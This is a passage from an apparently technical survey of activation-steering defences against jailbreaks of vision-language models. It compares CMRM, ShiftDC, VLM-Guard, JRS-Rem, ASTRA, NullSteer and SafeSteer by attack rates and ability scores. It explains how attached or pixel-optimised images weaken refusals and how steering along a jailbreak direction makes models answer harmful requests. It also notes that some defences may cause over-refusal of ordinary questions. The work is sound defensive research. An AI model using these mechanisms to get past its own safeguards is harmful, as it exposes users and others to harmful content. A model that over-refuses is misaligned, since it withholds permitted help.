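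| Model and source | Present objects affirmed, unsteered → VTI | Absent objects affirmed, unsteered → VTI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues | 76.8% → 82.1% | 17.1% → 9.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues | 90.2% → 78.4% | about 25% → 6.8% |
| Qwen-VL, Liu and colleagues | 71.2% → 78.2% | 4.2% → 7.8% |
| Qwen-VL, Zhang and colleagues | 82.4% → 79.0% | about 15% → 7.1% |

The steered models behave similarly in the two papers, so the disagreement about VTI's effect comes mostly from the unsteered baselines. On Qwen-VL, VTI nearly doubled false affirmations in the original paper and halved them in the rerun, but the steered rates differ by less than one percentage point. Sampling explains LLaVA-1.5's low score in the original paper, and a different prompt may explain why the unsteered models in the rerun answered "yes" so often.

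The best evidence for VTI's directions was that LLaVA-1.5 improved on both kinds of object, but the rerun did not reproduce this. Instead, VTI made "yes" less likely for both, as a general push towards "no" would. The steered model's rates are also close to those of the unmodified model in the greedy tests by Yin, Si and Wang.

None of the papers on the database method, Learn-to-Steer, OSGA or MESA reran VISTA, although its CHAIR_S of 20.4% on LLaVA-1.5 is lower than any of theirs. Comparing the published scores isn't safe because the baselines differ. Unsteered LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_S of 46.4% in the VISTA paper, 48.8% in MESA's and 53.0% in OSGA's, and its MME score ranges from 565 to 643. A useful rerun would test VISTA and MESA on the same images with the same decoding, and report recall and caption length for both.

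## CMRM and ShiftDC: undoing the shift that an image causes

A model that refuses a harmful request in plain text will often answer it once an image is attached. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on VLSafe, a set of harmful requests that come with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as text alone and to 61.5% with the images. With a blank image in place of the real one, the rate was still 56.9%. So about 92% of the rise comes from the presence of an image rather than what it shows.

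The effect is smaller on other requests. *VLM-GUARD* (2025), which presents one of the defences below, reports that a blank image raised the same model's unsafe answers from 15 to 34 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues argue that an image weakens safety by moving the model's activations away from those that text produces, so refusals learned from text don't carry over. Another possible cause is the training that turns a language model into a vision-language model. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that this training weakens safety even when the training data is safe. But a model that had simply forgotten how to refuse would also answer harmful text, and LLaVA refused nearly all of the VLSafe requests without an image.

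### CMRM: removing the whole shift

If the image-induced shift causes the problem, the obvious fix is to measure the shift and subtract it. Liu and colleagues call their version of this fix cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM).

Write $h_l(q)$ for the activation at layer $l$ when the model reads the request $q$ alone, and $h_l(q,v)$ when it also gets picture $v$. Let $v_0$ be a meaningless picture, such as a blank one. The difference $h_l(q,v_0) - h_l(q)$ is then the effect of having an image at all. CMRM subtracts it, with strength $\alpha$, from the activation for the real picture:

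$$h'_l(q,v) = h_l(q,v) - \alpha\,\big[h_l(q,v_0) - h_l(q)\big]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this rearranges to

$$h'_l(q,v) = h_l(q) + \big[h_l(q,v) - h_l(q,v_0)\big]$$

which is the text-only activation plus whatever the real picture adds beyond a blank one.

The printed equations are inconsistent about the sign. They define the vector the other way round, as text minus blank image, but one equation adds it, which matches the formula above, and another subtracts it. Using a blank image as the input shows that adding is correct. Adding the vector at full strength returns the text-only activation $h_l(q)$, as intended, while subtracting it gives $2h_l(q,v_0) - h_l(q)$, which is twice as far from the text-only activation as the uncorrected activation is.

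CMRM either computes a separate vector for each request or uses a single vector that captures the general trend over a data set. On VLSafe, the single vector lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 5.4%, and separate vectors lowered it to 3.2%. The small gap makes sense if most of the harm comes from an effect that every image shares.

Liu and colleagues report that CMRM has little effect on fluency or language ability. It might still impair vision, because it removes the whole shift that a blank image causes, and that shift may include information the model needs, such as that an image is present.

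### ShiftDC: removing one component

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, removes only the part of the shift that lies along a safety direction. It also measures the shift against a different text, which is the same request with the picture replaced by a caption that the model writes. The question alone would be a poor reference in MM-SafetyBench, because it looks harmless without the picture.

The safety direction $s$ is a difference in means over text-only requests with captions, harmless minus harmful. The harmful requests are 160 instructions from the eight clearly harmful MM-SafetyBench scenarios, and the harmless ones are 160 instructions from LLaVA's training dialogues. For a new input, the method computes the shift $m$ at the last token and subtracts its projection onto $s$:

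$$m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}, \qquad x' = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

Suppose the safety direction is (1,0), and a larger first coordinate means the request looks more harmless. The caption version has the activation (−2,1) and the image version has (1,4). The shift is (3,3), and its part along the safety direction is (3,0). Subtracting that part from the image version's activation gives (−2,4).

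The corrected activation has the caption's value on the safety coordinate and the picture's value on the other. Undoing the whole shift would have given (−2,1) and lost what the picture contributed. Projecting out the safety direction would have given (0,4), which looks more harmless than the caption version.

ShiftDC depends heavily on the caption. If the caption leaves out the harmful detail, ShiftDC has nothing to restore. ShiftDC can also move the activation towards the harmless side, which happens when a picture makes a request look more harmful than its caption does.

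Zou and colleagues motivate the method with linear probes on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. In the middle layers, probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy when the requests came with captions, but only about 65% when they came with pictures. Probes trained on requests with captions and tested on requests with pictures reached about 60%. They labelled about 95% of the harmless picture requests as harmless, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

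The shift's cosine similarity with the safety direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was also above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that images make the model represent a request as safer than it is.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts can reflect refusal as well as recognition of harm. A successful attack by definition moves the model from refusing to answering, so the shift it causes would line up with this direction even if the model still recognised the harm.

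### ShiftDC against a prompt and a caption

Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with two defences that don't change the activations. AdaShield adds a prompt telling the model to check the image and text for harmful content. ECSO replaces the picture with a caption, so that the backbone handles the request as text. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability where higher is better. The first three columns are for MM-SafetyBench's lettering pictures, with the split by scenario calculated from the full results.

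| Defence | All 13 scenarios | Advice and politics (5) | The other 8 | FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 96.0% | 52.7% | 62.4% | 30.5 |
| AdaShield | 42.6% | 90.5% | 12.7% | 12.4% | 27.2 |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% | 9.7% | 25.4 |
| ShiftDC | 39.7% | 87.9% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 30.4 |

The average of 39.7% understates how well ShiftDC works, because nearly all of the remaining "successes" are answers to questions about law, money, health and politics. In the eight clearly harmful scenarios, ShiftDC cut the rate by more than four fifths. The resulting rate is lower than the model's 22.5% on text-only versions of the same questions, so ShiftDC did more than cancel the effect of the image.

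ShiftDC beats the other two defences on safety by only about three to four points in those eight scenarios. Its main advantage is that it preserves the model's general performance. ECSO and ShiftDC both rely on a caption, but ECSO discards the picture, while ShiftDC keeps it and takes only a single coordinate from the caption at each layer. That probably explains why MM-Vet fell by five points with ECSO and hardly at all with ShiftDC. On MME, the other general test, ShiftDC left the perception score unchanged at 1507.4 and raised the cognition score from 355.7 to 356.2.

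The comparison is a little unfair to both ECSO and AdaShield. ECSO normally captions a picture only if the model judges its own first answer unsafe, so it would skip captioning for most harmless questions. Zou and colleagues captioned every picture without this check. They also used AdaShield's fixed, hand-written prompt instead of the version in which a second model refines the prompts.

Their scoring is also generous. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However", "illegal" and "important to note", so a model that complied and added a warning would count as safe. The same rule applies to every defence in the table, but the scores don't show how many requests the model really refused.

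ShiftDC needs two extra passes through the model, one to write the caption and one to read the activations for the caption version. This raised the average response time from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds on MM-SafetyBench and from 0.40 to 0.65 seconds on MME. The relative slowdown should be smaller for long answers, since the caption adds a fixed amount of time.

The correction worked best when it started in the middle layers. Correcting only the last ten layers left the attack rate high, and correcting every layer from the first onwards gave the worst results. Zou and colleagues suggest that the early layers don't yet contain a meaningful safety direction.

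They also found that AdaShield's prompt moved the activations towards the harmful side in most layers, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The prompt acts much like a fixed steering vector added to every input, which would explain why such prompts cause over-refusal. ShiftDC barely changed how often the models labelled harmless requests as harmful, though this doesn't directly measure how often they refused them.

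Zou and colleagues didn't test a random direction as a control. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) later ran this control on related directions in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*.

### VLM-Guard: a direction from the backbone

VLM-Guard computes its directions from LLaVA's language backbone, without measuring the image-induced shift, and applies them to requests with images. It uses 64 harmful and 64 harmless "How to" questions. For each pair of questions, it subtracts the harmless activation from the harmful one. It then stacks the differences into a matrix and keeps the first $m$ singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the differences. These vectors form the matrix $V$.

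The method has two steps. The first projects these directions out of the last token's activation:

$$h' = h - hV^{\mathsf T}V$$

The second applies only when the activation lies on the harmful side of the first direction. A gate $g$ is then 1, and otherwise 0:

$$h^* = h + \alpha\, g\, hV^{\mathsf T}V$$

The introduction describes this second step as a move opposite to the safety direction, but the formula adds the component along it. The formula is more plausible, because the differences are computed as harmful minus harmless. Adding the component therefore makes a harmful request look more harmful and a refusal more likely.

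It's harder to see how the first step helps. Arditi and colleagues found that projecting out such a direction makes text-only models answer harmful requests. If that holds here, the projection alone would weaken the model's defences, and any safety gain would have to come from the gated step. The two steps also conflict if they run in the order given, because the projection leaves no component for the gate to detect or amplify. *VLM-GUARD* doesn't report results for each step separately.

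VLM-Guard reduced unsafe answers from 34 to 6 out of 100 with a blank image, and from 72 to 6 on 100 requests that need both the text and the picture. Unsafe answers to text-only requests also fell, from 15 to 4, so VLM-Guard made the model more cautious in general and didn't just cancel the effect of images.

But prompting did nearly as well on the requests that need both text and picture, which matter most. Two safety prompts lowered the number of unsafe answers from 72 to 10 and 13. VLM-Guard left four fewer than the better prompt, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 requests. Its lead was clearer with the blank image, where the prompts left 32 and 24 unsafe answers.

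The only check on quality was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another language model. A fluent refusal has low perplexity, so a model that refused everything would pass. Without scores on harmless questions, we can't tell how much VLM-Guard worsens the model's answers to them.

### Does the image hide the harm?

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) think that a model given an image still recognises harm but fails to refuse. They object to the data behind the earlier view that images stop the model from recognising harm. In that data, the harmful phrase moves from the text into the picture. If the model then answers, the cause could be the image, the new wording or a picture that doesn't convey the idea, since some ideas, such as fraud, are hard to draw.

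They therefore kept the harmful text and added an image. LLaVA-1.5's activations formed three separate groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The first principal component separated harmless from harmful, and the second separated refused from answered. The answered requests did not lie among the harmless ones, which is where we would expect them if the image had hidden the harm.

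Linear probes separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers. But the harmless requests came from LLaVA's training dialogues and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks, so a probe could learn to tell them apart by source instead of by harmfulness.

Their other evidence is that harmful answers often contain safety warnings. They count these with a list of phrases, some of which are common in ordinary advice, such as "it is essential to". In the one full answer they publish, that phrase introduces a harmful instruction. The same answer ends with a real warning, but only after the model has complied. A late warning shows that the model can detect the harm in its own answer, but not that it had detected the harm when it began to write.

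The interventions are more convincing. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction $d$ as the average activation on answered harmful requests minus the average on refused ones, scaled to length one. Both groups are harmful, so this direction should mostly capture the difference between answering and refusing. They project the image-induced shift onto it:

$$s(q,v) = \big(h(q,v) - h(q)\big)\cdot d$$

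The JRS-Rem defence subtracts $s\,d$ from the activation if the cosine between the whole shift and $d$ exceeds 0.2. This cosine tends to be above 0.3 for successful attacks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs, so JRS-Rem leaves most harmless inputs unchanged. It uses the same algebra as ShiftDC, but with a different direction and with the bare text as the reference instead of a caption.

On HADES, a set of harmful requests with several kinds of pictures, JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%. Conversely, adding the jailbreak direction to requests that the model had refused made it answer 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. So the direction controls refusal in this model. It's still unclear whether the model recognises the harm, because the direction would have the same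 effect either way.

On HADES, images that were more harmful or more closely related to the text produced larger shifts along $d$ and more successful attacks. Image content therefore matters there, although a blank image is enough to cause most of the loss of safety on VLSafe.

The two explanations may apply to different requests. When the text is harmful and the image is blank, the image can't be hiding the harm, and the model receives the same words that it refuses without the image. When the harm is only in the picture, the model may well fail to detect it. The JRS-Rem results on LLaVA partly support this split. With the harm only in the picture, JRS-Rem lowered the attack rate on HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%, a much smaller drop than with harmful text. But on the other two models that Wei and colleagues tested, it worked well in both cases.

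Their own account doesn't easily explain that success. When the harm is in the picture, the text is harmless, and JRS-Rem resets the model's coordinate to the value it would have had with the text alone. It isn't obvious why this would produce a refusal. Perhaps the model instead gives a vague answer that the judges don't count as harmful.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined failures of this kind by reading 200 unsafe answers from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B to requests with harmless-looking text. In 37% of the answers, the model missed the risky part of the picture, and in the other 63% it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a safety matter. In one example, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about it as if it were any other mechanical object.

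In these cases, the model recognised the object but apparently not the harm. This is a third possibility, besides failing to read the picture and recognising the harm but complying anyway. An answer doesn't show everything the model represents internally, so the model could still have recognised the harm in some of the 63%.

Xiao and colleagues also found that harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while harmful parts of pictures received only 3.0% of the attention paid to the image. These shares aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually has far more tokens than a short question, so any one part of it tends to get a smaller share.

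### Reruns on old and new models

Wei and colleagues reran the earlier defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful text with pictures that combine an illustration and lettering. They checked each answer with a keyword list and two safety classifiers, and counted it as a successful attack only if at least two of the three classed it as one. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last three show results on tests of general ability.

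| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1755 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.3% | 22.2% | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1506 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 680 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1755 |

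CMRM did badly on every measure. MME has two yes/no questions about each picture, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, with extra points for getting both right. A model that always answered "yes" would score 700. With CMRM, LLaVA scored 680 and the two other models scored 702 and 640, so none did meaningfully better than a constant answer. The derivation gave reason to expect this damage to vision.

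The rerun used a separate vector for each input, the version that had reached 3.2% on VLSafe. Differences in the requests, judges, strength or choice of layers could explain part of the gap. The original equations also have contradictory signs, which could cause errors in a reimplementation.

ShiftDC's results depend on the data. When Wei and colleagues put the harmful content in the picture, ShiftDC lowered the MM-SafetyBench rate from 67.2% to 38.3%, close to the drop from 70.5% to 43.6% in the original tests with the same kind of picture. It lowered the HADES rate much less on LLaVA, where a safety direction taken from MM-SafetyBench may not work as well for other harmful requests. On another model, ShareGPT4V, the HADES rate fell further, from 71.7% to 26.5%.

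On LLaVA, AdaShield's fixed prompt prevented more attacks than either CMRM or ShiftDC on all three benchmarks. ShiftDC kept much more of the model's general ability than the prompt did, but this comparison did not reproduce the original finding that it also defends better. JRS-Rem beat the prompt on both safety and general ability, although its lead on RedTeam2K was only 0.3 points.

More than a third of the questions in MM-SafetyBench are about advice or politics, so JRS-Rem's rate of 11.7% is only possible if most of these no longer count as answered. The steered model may be refusing ordinary questions about health or savings, a drawback that the ability tests don't measure.

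Newer models leave less for these methods to fix, at least when the text is openly harmful. Wei and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, without any defence, answered only 2.4% of HADES requests and 6.0% of MM-SafetyBench requests. When the harm was in the picture, Xiao and colleagues still measured a rate of 43.1% for the same model on MM-SafetyBench. The two groups used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

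ShiftDC was designed for this case but helped little. Xiao and colleagues ran it on four newer models and eight sets of requests. It lowered the unsafe rate in 13 of the 32 combinations, raised it in 18 and left one unchanged. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 43.1% to 47.7%. ShiftDC made all four models less safe on both sets of requests with openly harmful text. It also lowered Gemma-3-12B's MME score from 2111 to 1479.

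One possible reason is that the formula removes the shift in either direction. If a newer model is more cautious with a picture than with a caption of it, ShiftDC removes that extra caution. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure the shifts needed to test this.

Their own method takes the average activation on harmful text that the model refuses and subtracts the average on requests with pictures that it answers but should refuse. It then refines this vector by training, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless questions. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the MM-SafetyBench rate from 43.1% to 23.1%. The MM-Vet score rose from 64.4 to 65.0, but the training used the MM-Vet questions as its harmless questions. The nearly unchanged MME score, 2389 compared with 2390, is better evidence that the vector did little damage.

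## ASTRA and NullSteer: steering harmful inputs and leaving harmless ones alone

Steering every input equally towards refusal may cause over-refusal or make ordinary answers worse if the steering is strong enough to stop attacks. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that their own vector, applied at a fixed strength, defended well but lowered scores on MM-Vet, the test of general ability.

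The ASTRA defence therefore adjusts how strongly it steers for each input. Later methods also adapt to the input. NullSteer uses a matrix that gives zero for a sample of harmless inputs, and SafeSteer uses a classifier. All three can fail by missing a harmful input or by steering a harmless one.

### ASTRA: a direction from attack images

ASTRA mainly defends against images whose pixels an attacker has optimised. With ordinary photographs, Qwen2-VL answered none of the harmful requests in the test, but with optimised images it answered 67% to 76%.

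Wang and colleagues first made 16 such images from ImageNet photographs. To find which parts of an attack image matter most, they masked random subsets of the image tokens 96 times and recorded how likely the model was each time to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many of its weights to zero, to score each image token's contribution to the attack.

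The vector compares each attack image $x_i$ with a copy $\tilde x_i$ in which the 15 highest-scoring tokens are masked:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i) - a(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the last token's activation at one middle layer. The user's question stays empty, so that the vector doesn't depend on a particular request. ShiftDC, by contrast, takes its safety direction from text.

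The next step is to decide how far to push. The cosine between the current activation and $v$ is a more useful measure if we first subtract a typical activation, because activations tend to cluster far from zero, which makes all their angles similar. Suppose $v$ points along (1,0), a harmless activation is (9,10) and a harmful one is (12,10). Their cosines with $v$ are only 0.67 and 0.77. If we subtract a typical activation of (10,10), they become (−1,0) and (2,0), with cosines of −1 and 1.

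ASTRA does this with a calibration average $h_0$, taken from the model's answers when asked what 21 ImageNet photographs show. For each token the model generates, it then applies

$$h' = h - \alpha \,\max\!\big(\cos(h - h_0,\, v),\, 0\big)\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Inputs on the harmless side of the average get no push. But the cosine ignores how far an activation is from the average. In the example, the activation (10.1,10) is almost average, yet its cosine is also 1 and it gets nearly as large a push as (12,10). Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a harmless input is unlikely to differ from the average in exactly the direction of $v$. Still, if harmless inputs scatter evenly around $h_0$, about half of them get some push.

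### ASTRA against familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The main test paired 110 harmful requests with newly tuned images, at four limits on how much the pixels could change. The table shows attack success rates averaged over these limits. One text vector comes from pairs of refusing and complying answers, and the other from written jailbreak templates.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
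|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 71.5% | 54.3% |
| Safety prompt | 39.3% | 48.9% | 25.9% |
| Text vector, jailbreak templates | 38.2% | 69.1% | 22.5% |
| Text vector, refusal pairs | 19.1% | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| ASTRA | 11.7% | 11.2% | 10.4% |

ASTRA clearly beat the safety prompt on all three models and added almost no time per token. Wang and colleagues conclude that text vectors transfer poorly to image attacks, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because ASTRA's vector also comes from images tuned in the same way as the test images, and its steering strength varies with the input. A fairer test would apply the refusal-pair vector with ASTRA's steering rule.

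In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on newer models. On tuned images, ASTRA lowered the average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL from 72.2% to 11.2%, while refusal pairs lowered it to 32.1%. ASTRA also did better on MM-SafetyBench, where it lowered the rate from 36.3% to 15.6%, against 30.3% for refusal pairs. The pictures and lettering in MM-SafetyBench are nothing like the images that produced ASTRA's vector, so a match between the vector and the attack can't explain this result, though the difference in how the two methods apply their vectors still might.

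An ablation on Qwen2-VL shows that ASTRA's token selection and calibration average both matter. The average attack rate was 39.9% when the vector came from the whole image instead of the 15 selected tokens, and 49.8% when it came from the selected tokens but the calibration average was left out.

Wang and colleagues also tried random vectors, which left the rate at 69.3%. This control is weaker than it looks because, in 3,584 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation. The cosine is therefore close to zero, and ASTRA's rule hardly changes the activation. The experiment shows that the rule needs a relevant direction to trigger it, but not that an equally large push in a random direction would fail.

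ASTRA's success against unfamiliar attacks depended on the model. Using a steering vector from only the most weakly altered images, it reduced the success rate of attacks with pictures and lettering from 43.3% to 8.8% on MiniGPT-4 and from 55.0% to 25.0% on LLaVA, but only from 61.3% to 40.0% on Qwen2-VL. For attacks with lettering alone, Qwen2-VL's rate fell from 38.8% to 33.8%, a difference of four requests out of 80. Text attacks with no tuned image became much less successful on all three models, although Qwen2-VL still answered 30.9% of them.

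In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran ASTRA on smaller versions of two of these models. ASTRA lowered the average attack success rate across eight kinds of input from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 25.6% to 22.5% on a 7B MiniGPT-4. One attack that tunes both the picture and the text still succeeded on 37 of 40 requests.

### ASTRA on harmless inputs

Wang and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that an overcautious model tends to refuse. ASTRA didn't increase refusals. With it, MiniGPT-4 still answered 87.6% of the questions, while LLaVA's answer rate rose from 98.0% to 98.8% and Qwen2-VL's from 73.6% to 74.0%. XSTest contains only text, so these results are only weak evidence of how ASTRA affects responses to harmless pictures that resemble attack images, such as a photograph of a warning label or a very noisy snapshot.

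The evidence on general ability is mixed. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization*, also tested ASTRA, as a baseline for a method that trains the steering vector. These are the MM-Vet scores from all three groups:

| Tested by | Model | Unsteered | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.6 | 30.6 |
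| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-7B | 23.3 | 19.7 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.1 | 25.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 50.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-13B | 32.6 | 17.7 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.6 | 14.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.1 | 48.7 |

The large losses in the last group may be unreliable. The two Qwen2-VL scores match those of Wang and colleagues exactly, and the unsteered MiniGPT-4 scores 13 points higher than in their tests. Wu and colleagues report that ASTRA cut Qwen2-VL's MME score from 1630 to 685, which is less than a model would get by always answering "yes". It's hard to see how a model that damaged could keep its MM-Vet score.

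The losses of 2.5 to 3.6 points that Zeng and colleagues measured seem a better guide. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength partly using other questions from MM-Vet and MMBench, the two ability tests they reported, so their results are for harmless inputs similar to those used for tuning. But both other groups were promoting a competing method and had less reason to tune ASTRA carefully.

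### NullSteer: a matrix that gives zero for harmless examples

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, seek a stronger assurance than a small cosine. Their method, NullSteer, collects activations from harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. It then finds the null space, which here means all directions perpendicular to every column. The matrix $P$ that projects activations onto this space gives $P h = 0$ for each harmless activation $h$ in $H_b$ and for any weighted sum of them.

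NullSteer passes every activation through $P$ before a second matrix $W$ decides on the push:

$$h' = h + \lambda\, W P h$$

Whatever $W$ contains, the sampled harmless activations stay exactly where they were. That leaves $W$ free to produce refusals elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues collect activations $H_m$ from harmful inputs and target activations $R$ from refusals, and choose $W$ to minimise

$$\|WPH_m - R\|^2 + a\,\|WP\|^2 + b\,\|WPH_m - V\|^2$$

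The first term makes the steering applied to harmful inputs resemble the refusal targets, and the second keeps the matrix small. $V$ holds harmful directions found in much the same way as ASTRA's steering vector.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the harmless examples are (2,0) and (3,0). They lie on the horizontal axis, so the null space is the vertical axis and $P$ turns $(x,y)$ into $(0,y)$. A harmful example lies at (2,2), and the push that makes the model refuse is (−4,2). A matrix that achieves this gives a push of $(-2y,\,y)$. With $\lambda = 1$:

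| Input | Activation | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sampled | (3,0) | (0,0) | (3,0) |
| Harmful, sampled | (2,2) | (−4,2) | (−2,4) |
| Harmless, new | (3,1) | (−2,1) | (1,2) |
| Harmful, new | (5,0) | (0,0) | (5,0) |

The first two rows show NullSteer working as intended. In the third row, a new harmless input differs slightly from the sample and gets half the push of the harmful example. In the fourth row, a harmful input lies among the harmless ones and gets no push.

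Zhu and colleagues describe the third term of their objective as discouraging harmful directions, but the printed term minimises the distance to $V$, which makes the push resemble a direction that points towards harm. In their ablation, using this term without the refusal target lowered MiniGPT-4's attack rate to 8.6%, close to the 8.4% from using the refusal target without this term. The code may use the opposite sign. If it doesn't, a push towards harm worked almost as well as one towards refusal, which would suggest that any large push breaks these attacks. A control with a random push of equal size would distinguish these explanations.

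### NullSteer's results

On the tuned images, NullSteer's average attack success rate was 9.8% on MiniGPT-4, 9.5% on Qwen2-VL and 8.4% on LLaVA. Each rate is about two points lower than ASTRA's, a difference of roughly two requests in 110. NullSteer had the lower rate at every pixel limit, but the ASTRA scores are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so the comparison is probably between separate experiments. A different batch of attack images could account for the two points.

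NullSteer also shares ASTRA's weakness on unfamiliar attacks. With NullSteer, Qwen2-VL still answered 38.5% of harmful requests with pictures and lettering and 32.5% of those with lettering alone, only one or two percentage points below its rates with ASTRA.

Steering does little damage on harmless inputs. On XSTest, the steered MiniGPT-4 answered 87.8% of safe questions, LLaVA 98.8% and Qwen2-VL 74.5%, all slightly above their unsteered rates. MM-Vet scores rose from 19.4 to 21.1 on MiniGPT-4, fell from 32.6 to 31.2 on LLaVA and barely changed on Qwen2-VL. These results are good, but they don't demonstrate the guarantee that activations on harmless inputs stay exactly the same. If the activations were unchanged, only the randomness of sampling would alter the scores, and the published scores aren't enough to distinguish that from the effect of a small remaining shift.

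### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is exact for the sampled activations and their weighted sums, but that sample is tiny. Zhu and colleagues found that general ability stopped improving at about eight harmless activations. In a 13B model, an activation has 5,120 numbers, and eight examples span at most eight dimensions. The null space therefore has at least 5,112 dimensions, and the guarantee doesn't cover activations with a component in it. The activation for a new harmless question about a chart or a joke will almost certainly have one.

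A much larger sample wouldn't simply fix this. If the harmless examples outnumber the dimensions and vary in all of them, no direction is perpendicular to every example, so the exact null space is empty. NullSteer then has to keep directions in which harmless activations are small but not zero, so steering changes those activations slightly. Zhu and colleagues motivate part of their calculation by assuming far more examples than dimensions, but in that case the exact guarantee allows no steering.

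The guarantee also applies to activations, not to whole conversations. NullSteer acts on each activation as the model generates text, and the activations for a new answer aren't in the sample either.

Eight examples probably work so well because activations have a large part in common, whatever the input. A few harmless examples are enough to capture that shared part, and $P$ removes it, much as ASTRA does by subtracting its calibration average, leaving mostly what distinguishes one input from another. The formula for $W$ also makes it respond only to directions that occur in the harmful examples, so a harmless input is steered strongly only if it resembles those examples. This design is reasonable, but it relies on how inputs happen to be distributed rather than on the null-space proof.

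Fu and colleagues avoid the choice between zero and non-zero. Their method, CARE, ranks directions by how much harmful activations vary along them compared with harmless ones. With $C_m$ and $C_b$ as the covariance matrices of the two sets, it solves

$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

and takes the 256 directions $u$ with the largest ratios $\lambda$. It removes these from every input, with no test for harm, and fills the gap with values from harmless activations. On MM-SafetyBench this lowered Qwen2.5-VL's attack rate to 8.7%, while removing random directions left it at 36.1%, almost the undefended rate. The cost was a relative loss of 5.7% on MM-Vet, and 3.2% on LLaVA-OneVision.

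### SafeSteer: a classifier decides

SafeSteer uses a separate classifier to decide whether to steer. For each input, it runs the model with and without a safety prefix, a short text that begins "As an AI assistant", and takes the difference between the activations. Zeng and colleagues consider this raw vector noisy, so they collect many such vectors in advance and find the five directions that account for most of their variation. These directions span what they call the safety subspace. For a new input, they amplify the part of the raw vector inside that subspace and shrink the rest.

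The classifier is a small network that reads the model's last layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the input is harmful. It sets the strength of the push:

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(2p - 1)$$

With $\alpha_0 = 1$, an input with $p = 0.9$ gets a push of 0.8 towards safety, and SafeSteer also adds the safety prefix to the answer. An input with $p = 0.1$ gets no prefix and a push of 0.8 in the opposite direction, which is supposed to make the answer more informative. If the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, SafeSteer therefore pushes the model away from refusing it, which is worse than not steering at all.

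On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zeng and colleagues added the parts one at a time and counted successful attacks on 320 inputs:

| Configuration | Successful attacks | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only where the classifier detects harm | 68 | 27.8 |
| Plus the raw vector | 43 | 28.0 |
| Plus the safety subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
| Plus strength that varies with $p$ | 19 | 29.8 |

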